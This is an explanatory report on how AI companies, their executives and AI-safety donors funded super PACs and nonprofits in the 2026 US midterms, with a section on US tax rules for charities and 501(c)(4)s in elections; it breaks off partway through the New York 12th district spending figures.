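State races are cheaper than congressional ones, and states have written most of the AI laws that companies object to. States also run their own disclosure systems, so a count based only on federal filings will miss nearly all of Meta's election spending.

In federal races, Alphabet, Google's parent company, has taken the more traditional route of giving limited donations to candidates of both parties through a corporate PAC, as Amazon and Microsoft do. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, has no PAC of its own.

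Meta began to cut back during the summer. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to the company in July and August, and the California group returned $3 million in August. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain further.

### Pulling back before November

The two big AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analyzed FEC records a few days before the election and found that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs, including those on Public First's side, had gone to contested general-election races. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and Public First had spent $1.1 million, almost all of it in the last few days.

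Critics of the industry think public anger forced it to retreat. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hate the data center boom. Jeff Hauser, director of the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning group that opposes corporate influence, argued that candidates no longer want Leading the Future's help, according to newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει*, a Greek account of a MarketWatch report. An anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley said of the committee, "They're trying to hide right now," according to Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026).

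Leading the Future was already backing likely winners in the spring, before the Bores primary. In May it announced $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, where it backed Julia Letlow, Kurt Alme and Kevin Hern, all Republicans endorsed by Trump. In one Texas primary, it stayed out of the first round, then spent $579,000 on Tom Sell after he won 40 percent of the vote, more than double any rival's share. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the strategy was "to elect kindred spirits." According to a New York Times count cited in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, $52.6 million of the two networks' spending went to safe seats.

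The networks have practical reasons for choosing races this way. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter in a crowded primary but makes little difference in a Senate race where both parties are spending heavily. A group that wants allies in both parties also antagonizes one of them if it helps the other win a majority. The 5 percent figure therefore reflects how the networks choose races more than it reflects public opinion.

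The donors' behavior is better evidence of a retreat. Besides Meta's refunds, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future (Stan 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported October 1). He told OpenAI staff that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives with the decision. Brockman's explanation suggests he was responding to his employees, some of whom favor stricter AI rules and had criticized the donations.

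The network still reported $34 million in cash shortly before the election, which suggests that a shortage of funds did not keep it out of close races. It did spend heavily on one contested Senate seat, in South Carolina, where American Mission put more than $2 million behind the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost with 46.5 percent of the vote. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on the Republican House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Most of the network's money had gone to people who were expected to win, and dozens of them did.

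The network was also preparing to argue more openly about data centers. Build American AI announced a multimillion-dollar campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin to defend their construction, provided that companies cover their own costs. It cites Texas as a model because Governor Greg Abbott has required companies to pay for the infrastructure they use. The group plans to expand the campaign as state legislatures draft bills for their 2027 sessions.

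## How do supporters of AI regulation raise and spend election money?

Supporters of AI regulation raise election money in two main ways. Rich donors give large sums to Public First, a network that buys its own advertising. Individuals, many of them AI researchers, give capped amounts directly to candidates. Guardrails Alliance and a few other small super PACs are also active.

### Public First's nonprofit and super PACs

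Brad Carson founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They announced in November 2025 that they would raise $50 million and run separate Democratic and Republican super PACs, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Carson had already co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation while president of the University of Tulsa, and he left the university in May 2025 to lead it, according to Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026). He has fought preemption through that organization while using Public First to help elect the people who will vote on it.

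The network's central body, the 501(c)(4) Public First Action, funds three super PACs. Koltai found these transfers in federal filings available shortly before the election:

| Super PAC | Whom it supports | Received from Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Public First PAC | both parties | $1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson | Democrats | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart | Republicans | $7.9 million |

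In June 2026, the nonprofit Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Outsiders can check only the $24.3 million in the table.

Public First PAC mainly collects money from named donors and passes it on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million in May, and five other Anthropic employees gave a combined $2.15 million in June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tracker based on federal filings. The six gave almost two-thirds of the $4.9 million the PAC had raised. It sent $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values.

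Public First said after the election that it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The three super PACs had received only about $28 million from the nonprofit and Public First PAC's named donors by late October. Much of the rest of the $63 million was probably the nonprofit's own spending, which can include advertising that doesn't legally count as campaigning. Counting education spending as midterm spending makes a group look stronger to legislators than its filings suggest, and Leading the Future's announced totals have the same effect.

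### What Anthropic's money may pay for

Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and did not mention any limit on using it for elections. Bloomberg's headline was "Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety" (Birnbaum), and most of the press also assumed the money would support candidates.

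In April, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections," according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said in its announcement that neither gift may "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office."

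The nonprofit can fund super PACs, but only with money from donors other than Anthropic. Of the $80 million it claimed to have raised by June, $20 million came from Anthropic. That left about $60 million that Anthropic's terms didn't restrict, far more than the super PACs received.

The gift still helps the election campaign indirectly, because when Anthropic pays for polling or policy advertising, other donors' money can go to elections instead. Tax rules strengthen this effect. Electoral politics may not be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must stay below half of the group's spending. On that reading, each dollar of Anthropic's that goes to education lets the nonprofit spend almost another dollar of other donors' money on elections.

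The line between education and campaigning is also blurry. One Public First Action ad said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Because it didn't tell anyone how to vote, it doesn't necessarily count as political activity. On the day of Anthropic's first gift, Public First Action announced ads supporting Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who was running for governor of Tennessee. The public can't tell whose money paid for any of these ads. Anthropic's published terms mention only candidates, so as worded they don't cover ballot initiatives.

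For two months, neither Anthropic nor Public First corrected the press's mistake. Transformer argued that the mistake helped them, because politicians saw a rich company behind the group and expected it to give more.

Most donors to the super PACs are anonymous. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer calculated in April that unnamed donors other than Anthropic had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. Leading the Future, in contrast, names the donors behind its super PACs. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who openly gave Public First's side $500,000, told Transformer that routing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard." The practice is standard, but it's awkward for a group that lists accountability and transparency as its top AI issue. Some of the anonymous donors may work at Anthropic, and voters have no way to find out.

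### How Public First picks candidates

In February, Public First Action called on candidates to state their positions on AI and said it wanted AI to become a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The group later backed 17 congressional candidates, ten of whom won.

The network's clearest choices were state legislators who had written AI laws. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, and Manny Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's 2024 act. The network spent far more on Bores, another of these legislators, than on anyone else. His race, which he lost, accounts for $13.2 million of the network's $23.3 million in Citation Needed's tally, which lags behind the latest filings.

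The network also backed sitting members of Congress. It spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission and narrowly beat a progressive challenger. In Utah, Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 in one week on ads for Republican Celeste Maloy, according to Deseret News (2026). Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

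Other spending choices are harder to explain by AI policy. Defending Our Values, part of the Public First network, spent about $808,000 supporting Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma, and Leading the Future supported him too. The two networks disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, so at least one probably wanted access to a likely winner. A commenter on a Transformer article complained that Public First was funding MAGA conservatives with no real commitment to AI safety.

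Supporters of AI regulation have good reason to spend money on winning Republican support, since a federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate. In July, Public First Action announced a separate $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's gift could legitimately fund this kind of work. Spending on candidates who have promised nothing on AI is a weaker way to build that support.

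### Guardrails Alliance and the smaller committees

Guardrails Alliance makes the AI industry's money a campaign issue. Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched the super PAC in June 2026 with money from tech workers, labor unions and parents. It had about $5 million and hoped to reach $15 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Its filing for the end of June listed less than $400,000 in cash, so it had either spent most of the $5 million in under two weeks or not yet collected it.

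Guardrails Alliance can't outspend Leading the Future. It plans to tell people who already dislike AI where the industry is spending its money (Wimbish 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*). Its first ads supported Bores. In October it launched a push against industry-backed Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts (Curi 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Action warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

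This approach costs less than building up a candidate from nothing, because the group only has to publicize a fact the candidate would rather not discuss. It is also a threat that a small group can carry out only a few times per election.

Two other committees mainly supported Bores. Chris Larsen, a billionaire crypto investor, launched You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million on him, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). DREAM NYC began with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee. A government accountability group said DREAM NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

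### Capped donations and the forums that organize them

Hard money, which is donated directly to campaigns, can't match these totals. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that by the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 campaign donations totaling more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 totaling more than $300,000. Many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work in areas related to safety. Anthropic employees gave the most to Bores ($186,000) and Wiener (more than $110,000).

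Campaigns still prefer hard money because they control it. They can spend it on staff or rallies, and they choose the message. An outside group that makes a mistake can hurt the candidate it means to help, as Flynn's supporters learned in Oregon.

Hard money is also scarce. Because each donor's contributions are capped, a movement needs many committed donors with a few thousand dollars to spare. Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, argues that such donors give AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, its unusual access to hard money. Employees of AI companies fit this description well.

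Much of the organizing happens on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site whose users have worried about AI for years. Eric Neyman, who put together a group to rank political donations, published a long case for Bores on October 20, 2025, the day Bores entered the race. He asked readers to use a special donation link so the campaign would know they cared about AI safety.

He also urged them to give the same day. Campaigns advertise their first-day totals, and unions and politicians prefer to endorse someone who looks able to win. A strong start can also persuade rivals not to run. The second $3,500 of a full donation adds to these totals even though the campaign can't spend it before the general election, and the donor gets it back if the candidate loses the primary.

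This kind of giving has drawbacks. Three-quarters of Bores's campaign donations came from outside New York, largely from wealthy AI safety supporters, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Neyman thought that most AI safety researchers who hadn't recently donated to Democrats should give either a lot or nothing, because donating could hurt their careers.

### What was a donation to Bores worth?

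Neyman estimated how much money would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Extra votes change the result only if the candidate would otherwise lose by a small margin, so the estimate depends on how likely that is and on what a vote costs:

**cost of one percentage point = (1,000 × v) ÷ (p × m × (1 − d))**

- *v* is the cost of gaining one vote. Neyman used $300, a rough $100 rule for primaries that he tripled for New York.
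- *p* is the chance, in percent, that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes and got 1.6.
- *m* is how much more an early donation is worth than a late one. He used 2.5 on launch day and 2 for the rest of 2025.
- *d* is the share of the benefit lost because a richer Bores would provoke more spending against him. He used 10 percent, or 0.1.

For launch day, the formula gives $300,000 ÷ (1.6 × 2.5 × 0.9), or about $83,000, which Neyman rounded to $85,000. By that calculation, twelve people giving the $7,000 maximum would have raised Bores's chance from Neyman's starting estimate of 20 percent to about 21 percent. For later in 2025, the formula gives about $104,000.

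Michael Dickens checked Neyman's estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought its structure was reasonable but replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. Neyman's 50 percent interval for a launch-day donation ran from $40,000 to $170,000, while Dickens's, for a donation later in 2025, ran from $36,000 to $380,000.

The difference comes mostly from the cost of a vote. Dickens was so unsure of it that the top of his middle range was ten times the bottom. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps Neyman's other values for a donation later in 2025:

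| Assumption | Neyman's value | Values tried | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| cost of a vote | $300 | $95 to $950 | $33,000 to $330,000 |
| early-money multiplier | 2 | 3 to 1.33 | $69,000 to $157,000 |
| share lost to opponents' response | 10% | 0 to 50% | $94,000 to $188,000 |
| chance of a narrow loss | 1.6% | 1.2% | $135,000 |

The vote costs span a tenfold range centered on Neyman's $300, and the multipliers are Dickens's. The 50 percent loss is only an illustration, because Dickens suspected that 10 percent was too low but had no evidence for another figure. The 1.2 percent comes from a simpler model in which every winning margin up to 30 points is equally likely. The cost of a vote changes the answer by a factor of ten, and no other input changes it by much more than a factor of two. That cost also has the weakest support, since Neyman admitted that he had no good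 source for it.

In April 2026, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) lowered the estimated effect of $3,500 from twelve votes to about five, or $700 a vote, because so much money had already entered the race. The bonus for early money had also expired. A closer race made each vote more valuable, but $3,500 now added only a little over 0.01 percentage points, so one point cost a little under $350,000, about four times the launch-day figure.

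Like Weigel, Neyman thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores, so both the sign and the size of *d* are uncertain. Bores's loss in June is weak evidence about the model, because Neyman had given Bores only a 30 percent chance of winning.

The formula also doesn't cover what happens after election day. Neyman guessed that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, but election data can't test that. A donor persuaded by the estimate is mostly relying on this guess, because whether $85,000 for one percentage point is cheap depends on it.

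### Is this one AI company's money against another's?

Critics of both networks say voters are watching two AI companies fight over who writes the rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as one small group that has given more than $180 million to affiliated super PACs and dark money groups. On this view, a legislator who owes her seat to Public First is no more independent than one who owes it to Leading the Future.

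OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, while its president is one of the largest donors to the side opposed to AI regulation. Anthropic does not allow its own donations to be used in elections, while its chief executive and employees fund a super PAC. Both companies rely on a distinction between the firm and the people who run it, which is no more convincing for one than for the other.

Anthropic replies that effective AI governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency rules should exempt smaller developers. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, says, "If I had my druthers, none of these PACs would exist," but since the Supreme Court allows them, he prefers that some of the money support regulation.

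The policies Anthropic supports are better evidence of its motives than either side's account. In its July announcement, Anthropic called for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models, all of which would cost it money. It also called for tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. These two measures may be good for national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. One of Defending Our Values' first ad campaigns, for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, promoted his support for chip controls. The objection about motives is therefore much stronger against chip controls and the distillation crackdown than against audits and incident reports. Public First could show its independence by backing a candidate whose AI bill Anthropic opposed.

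Voters may not care about these distinctions. McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that Politico's polling found Americans don't notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies or tech money. Two people familiar with the plans of Carson, the advocate in the headline, told Politico that he will probably run, and large AI safety donor groups are encouraging him. If he runs, he would be asking for support from politicians his own network has spent money to elect, which would give critics a reason unrelated to Anthropic to question the network's choices.

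## What may a nonprofit legally do in an election?

Many organizations that do AI safety research and public education are charities, or 501(c)(3)s, and tax law gives them much less political freedom than Public First Action or Build American AI. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background* (2022) explains that the restrictions tighten as the tax benefits grow. Donors can deduct gifts to charities but not gifts to 501(c)(4)s or super PACs. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift costs her $650,000 when it goes to a charity and the full $1 million when it goes to a super PAC.

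### The ban on supporting candidates

A charity may not support or oppose any candidate for national, state or local public office. Congress adopted this rule, known as the Johnson Amendment, in 1954 at the suggestion of Senator Lyndon Johnson. It prohibits even small amounts of campaigning. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can charge a charity 10 percent of what it spent on a campaign, and another 100 percent if the charity doesn't correct the violation in time. The IRS can also revoke the charity's tax exemption, after which the charity can't become a 501(c)(4).

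The hard cases are statements about policy. A charity may take a position on an issue that divides the candidates, as long as it doesn't favor one of them. To judge whether a statement does, the IRS weighs seven factors, which *Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) applies to invented cases. In one case, a university buys newspaper ads shortly before a primary. The ads say that a senator has opposed measures like a pending bill on college access, and they ask readers to tell him to vote for the bill. In another, an education group runs radio ads about underfunded schools shortly before an election and asks listeners to tell the governor what they think.

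| Factor | University's ad | Education group's ad |
|---|---|---|
| identifies a candidate | yes | yes |
| approves or disapproves of the candidate's position | yes | not openly |
| runs close to the election | yes | yes |
| mentions voting or the election | no | no |
| concerns an issue that divides the candidates | no | yes |
| belongs to a continuing series on the issue | not stated | no |
| coincides with a vote or other non-electoral event | yes | no |
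| **IRS's conclusion** | **legal** | **illegal** |

The university criticizes the senator more openly than the education group criticizes the governor, but a vote on its bill is coming up and the senator's opponents haven't made education an issue. An AI safety charity would be in a similar position if it asked a senator to support the FRONTIER Act just before a scheduled vote. The same request during the Bores primary would have been much riskier because AI was already a campaign issue. As AI safety supporters make AI matter more in elections, their charities can safely say less about it beforehand.

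A charity can illegally intervene in an election without naming a candidate. In another IRS example, a charity's director tells guests at a fundraising dinner that the district needs mass transit and that they should use their power when they vote for state senator. The candidates disagree about transit, so the charity has broken the law.

### Voter guides, forums and registration drives

Charities may educate voters if they don't favor anyone. They can publish legislators' voting records or candidates' answers to a questionnaire if these cover a wide range of issues and show no bias. The need for a wide range is a problem for an organization that works only on AI, because the IRS may treat a compilation of votes on a narrow range of issues as campaigning if a charity distributes it widely during a campaign. A charity can still print votes on its own issue in a newsletter for its usual readers,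 if it doesn't time the newsletter to an election or comment on anyone's fitness for office.

A charity may not legally rate candidates, even fairly. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled against New York City's bar association for rating judicial candidates on their competence. The IRS also ruled against an organization that asked candidates to sign a code of fair campaign practices and published the names of those who signed or refused. A charity that did the same with an AI safety pledge would probably break the law too, so scorecards and pledges are safer in a 501(c)(4).

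A charity can host a candidate forum if it gives every candidate an equal chance to speak and doesn't signal approval of anyone. The IRS also considers whether the questions cover a broad range of issues, which counts against a forum devoted to AI. A charity can also run voter registration drives if they are neutral. In one IRS example of prohibited activity, an environmental group phones voters, asks for their views and offers a ride to the polls only to those who agree with the challenger.

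A nonprofit's employees keep their own political rights. A researcher at an AI safety charity can donate to a candidate and endorse him publicly, as long as she speaks for herself and doesn't use the charity's resources. In the IRS's examples, a hospital's chief executive may appear in a candidate's ad with his job title listed for identification, but a university president may not endorse a candidate in his alumni newsletter column, even if he pays for his share of the printing.

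### Weak enforcement and the dispute over churches

The IRS rarely revokes a charity's tax exemption, the harshest penalty for campaigning. The IRS (2008) reported that it found campaigning at more than two-thirds of the charities it had examined over such allegations since 2004, but proposed revocation in only a few egregious cases. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica later found at least 20 churches that had broken the ban on campaigning within two years, more than the IRS had investigated in the past decade, according to KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026).

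AI safety charities shouldn't rely on this leniency. Weak enforcement leaves officials free to choose which charities to examine, and many AI safety groups oppose the current administration's policy on state AI laws.

In July 2025 the IRS agreed to stop enforcing the ban against several Texas churches that had sued over it. The agreement covered only what a church tells its congregation about elections through its usual channels, in connection with religious services. On March 31, 2026, Judge Cam Barker dismissed the case, ruling that federal law generally prevents courts from blocking a tax before the government collects it. The agreement therefore never took effect, and the ban applied in full to the November midterms, according to the National Law Review's *Religious Organizations and Political Activity* (2026).

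The administration is still trying to loosen the rule for churches. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised new guidance in April, and in September the Justice Department asked a federal appeals court to overturn the dismissal, according to The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates*. Some pastors haven't waited for a change, including the head of a New Mexico megachurch, who endorsed Republican candidates for Congress and governor before the midterms, according to Christianity Daily's *Megachurch Pastor's Political Endorsements Renew Debate Over Johnson Amendment*.

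A victory for the churches wouldn't directly help an AI safety charity, because the agreement left out secular nonprofits. Americans United for Separation of Church and State, which tried to intervene in the case, called the exclusion unfair.

### How much lobbying can a charity do?

Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and charities may do some of it. Tax law distinguishes direct lobbying, in which a charity contacts legislators or their staff, from grass-roots lobbying, in which it urges the public to contact them.

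A lot of policy work falls outside both categories. A charity can publish nonpartisan research on a bill without calling for its passage or defeat. It can also try to influence a regulation, because contacting an executive agency generally isn't lobbying unless the charity asks officials to support or oppose a bill. An AI safety charity could therefore respond to the Federal Trade Commission's July proposal on state AI laws without using any of its lobbying allowance.

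By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. No statute defines the phrase, and judges look at everything the charity does, including the work of its volunteers. In 1955 an appeals court decided that lobbying was not substantial when it made up less than 5 percent of an organization's activities. In 1974 another court decided that lobbying was substantial when it took up roughly 16 to 20 percent of an organization's spending and was important to its mission. A charity that goes too far can lose its exemption, and the IRS has no smaller penalty to impose.

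Most public charities other than churches can choose a clearer rule, known as the 501(h) election, by filing a one-page form. This rule counts only money and sets the limit on a sliding scale. For a charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission, the limit works out as follows:

| Part of the charity's yearly spending | Share it may spend on lobbying | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| first $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
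| next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| remaining $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| **Total** | | **$250,000** |

Grass-roots lobbying may use only a quarter of the overall limit, or $62,500. Fundraising costs don't count as spending on the mission, so if $200,000 of the $2 million went to fundraising, the overall limit would fall to $240,000.

The penalty for exceeding the lobbying limit is mild. The charity pays 25 percent of the excess, so it would owe $12,500 if it spent $300,000 on lobbying. It loses its exemption only if it normally spends more than 150 percent of its limit, which the IRS judges over four years. This charity would have to average more than $375,000 a year on all lobbying, or more than $93,750 a year on grass-roots lobbying alone.

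The 501(h) election suits small charities best. It lets a charity with a $2 million budget spend 12.5 percent of it on lobbying, a level that the two court decisions leave uncertain. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, no charity that makes the election may spend more than $1 million on lobbying, a limit it reaches at a budget of $17 million. Congress set this limit in 1976 and hasn't adjusted it for inflation. The limit is 2 percent of a $50 million budget, so a large charity may be able to lobby more under the vague "substantial part" test if it accepts the risk.

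A business can't deduct a gift to a charity that lobbies on matters of direct financial interest to the business if a principal purpose of the gift was to get around the rule that lobbying expenses aren't deductible. This applies to AI companies whether they support or oppose regulation.

### Why a ballot initiative counts as lobbying

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that citizens place before voters by collecting signatures. Since it has no candidates, the ban on charities campaigning for or against candidates doesn't apply. Voters act as legislators in an initiative, so tax law treats a charity that asks them to vote yes as lobbying legislators directly.

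The charity's appeals to the public about a ballot initiative therefore come under its larger limit. The $2 million charity could spend only $62,500 a year urging Californians to call their legislators about an AI bill, but up to $250,000 urging them to vote for an AI initiative, if it did no other lobbying.

Spending on a ballot measure starts to count as lobbying once people circulate the petition for signatures, according to the Alliance for Justice's *Ballot Measures and Public Charities* (2019). Earlier research, coalition-building and drafting of the text generally don't count, though drafting does if it is closely tied to an active campaign. State campaign-finance law applies separately.

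Promoting an initiative through a politician is risky. In 1991 the IRS treated material for a statewide referendum as electoral spending because it displayed a politician's name and picture, although he hadn't yet announced his candidacy. Even the biggest charities can spend only $1 million a year on lobbying under the 501(h) rule, so they are also poorly suited to paying for a large statewide campaign. A 501(c)(4) has no such limit.

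### How much campaigning can a 501(c)(4) do?

Campaigning can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. The statute itself is stricter, requiring these groups to operate "exclusively" for social welfare, which doesn't include campaigning, but under a Treasury regulation "exclusively" means "primarily." Neither defines "primarily." The usual limit of half a group's activities is an interpretation that the IRS and most nonprofits have followed for years, according to the Elias Law Group. It isn't clear whether to measure money or time.

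A 2025 court ruling made the rule less certain. Judge Jia Cobb ruled for Freedom Path, a Texas advocacy group that had applied for 501(c)(4) status, and found the IRS's tests unconstitutionally vague. According to Thomson Reuters, she objected that officials had no guidance on how to weigh the factors or how many must be present for an activity to count as campaigning. KPMG (2025) explains that she couldn't simply send the case back for clearer rules because Congress has repeatedly used its spending bills to stop the IRS from writing them. The ruling applies only to Freedom Path.

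A separate appeals court decision, *Memorial Hermann*, points toward a stricter limit. The court applied a 1945 Supreme Court standard under which a group can lose its exemption over a single significant activity outside its exempt purpose (Tuck, Dickerson and Reid, 2025, *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*). The case was about benefits to health care providers, but the reasoning could extend to campaigning. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) goes further, arguing that the statute forbids 501(c)(4)s to spend anything on campaigns. At a hearing in May, the government asked Cobb not to set a precise limit (Glover, 2026, *US Asks Court To Reject Bright-Line IRS Political Activity Test*).

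Public First Action gave its super PACs $24.3 million, about 30 percent of the $80 million it said it had raised by June. If it spent the rest on policy work, it would easily pass the usual test but might fail the stricter one in *Memorial Hermann*. The stricter test would also leave Build American AI, on the other side of the AI fight, less room to campaign.

A 501(c)(4) that spends money on elections also owes a 21 percent tax on either its net investment income or its electoral spending, whichever is smaller. A group that earned $1 million on its investments and spent $5 million on elections would owe $210,000. Groups that spend donations as they arrive owe little or nothing because they have little or no investment income.

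A 501(c)(4) doesn't have to give its donors' names even to the IRS, but it must report independent expenditures above a certain size to the Federal Election Commission.

### Keeping linked organizations apart

Many advocacy groups set up a charity and a 501(c)(4) side by side. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, is linked to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4). The action fund co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed. The charity can raise tax-deductible donations for research and education, and the action fund can lobby without a cap.

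The two organizations may have overlapping boards, but they must be separate corporations with separate records and finances. If they share staff or offices, they have to reimburse each other at market rates. Suppose a charity pays an employee $120,000 a year and she spends a quarter of her time lobbying for a bill on the action fund's behalf. The fund should repay $30,000, plus its share of benefits and rent. If it doesn't, the charity is paying for the lobbying, which counts toward its limit, or, if she was working to elect a candidate instead, the charity has broken the ban.

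Renting a contact list to a candidate can also count as campaigning, even at a normal price. In one IRS example, a theater campaigns by renting its mailing list at a normal price to a candidate who supports arts funding while refusing to rent it to other candidates.

The structure can include a super PAC as a third part, as the Public First network does. The 501(c)(4) may fund the super PAC, but the charity may not create or fund one. A charity's directors can start a political committee as private citizens if they use none of the charity's resources. The charity also can't legally send money to a campaign through the 501(c)(4), because the ban covers indirect support.

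### Why private foundations can do less

A private foundation is a charity that gets its money from one or a few people, families or companies, and it usually makes grants to other organizations. The ban on campaigning applies to it as well. Unlike a public charity, it pays a 20 percent tax on any money it spends on lobbying, and a further 100 percent if it doesn't correct the violation. Ballot measures count as legislation, so the tax also applies to money it spends on an initiative campaign. It may fund a voter registration drive only if the drive is nonpartisan, covers at least five states, isn't limited to one election period and meets several other conditions.

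Foundations can pay for policy research, and they can give general support to public charities that do some lobbying, as long as they don't earmark the money for it. These rules make it much easier to raise foundation money for a report on AI risk than for a campaign to pass a law.

Under these rules, an AI company founder who puts shares into a foundation gets a tax deduction, but that money can never go to a super PAC. If she wants to spend some of her wealth on elections, she has to set that part aside before she donates and give up the deduction on it. The named donors to Public First's super PACs, including Dario Amodei, gave as individuals.

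## What happened in New York's 12th district in 2026?

The two AI networks fought each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, each spending millions of dollars. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person in the country, according to Michigan Public. Democrats win it easily, so the primary in effect chooses the representative. Jerry Nadler, who had been in Congress since 1992, announced in September 2025 that he would retire, and local politicians rushed to run for a seat the winner could expect to keep for a long time.

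Alex Bores entered the race on October 20. He is a computer scientist who had represented the Upper East Side in the State Assembly since 2023, and he was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. His original bill, much tougher than the law Governor Hochul signed that December, would have made developers hold back any model that risked causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the bill. On November 17 the group congratulated Bores on becoming Leading the Future's first target.

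Eight Democrats were on the ballot. Bores and three others led in polls, fundraising and local press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Micah Lasher represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly and had worked for both Nadler and Hochul. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had a large following on social media. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, promised to impeach President Trump. The candidates agreed on most issues, and in one interview Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher differed.

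On June 23, 2026, Lasher won 41,940 votes, or 38.9 percent, and Bores won 37,637, or 34.9 percent. Schlossberg came third with 10.9 percent. Neyman had estimated in April that a $3,500 donation bought five votes. At that rate, Bores would have needed about 860 more such donations to make up the 4,303 votes he lost by.

### Reconciling the spending figures

The largest outside spenders, with the amounts given in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, were:

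| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | against Bores | over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the Public First network | for Bores | over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, Chris Larsen's super PAC | for Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, a super PAC with donors from AI companies and effective altruism | for Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | for Lasher | at least $10 million |

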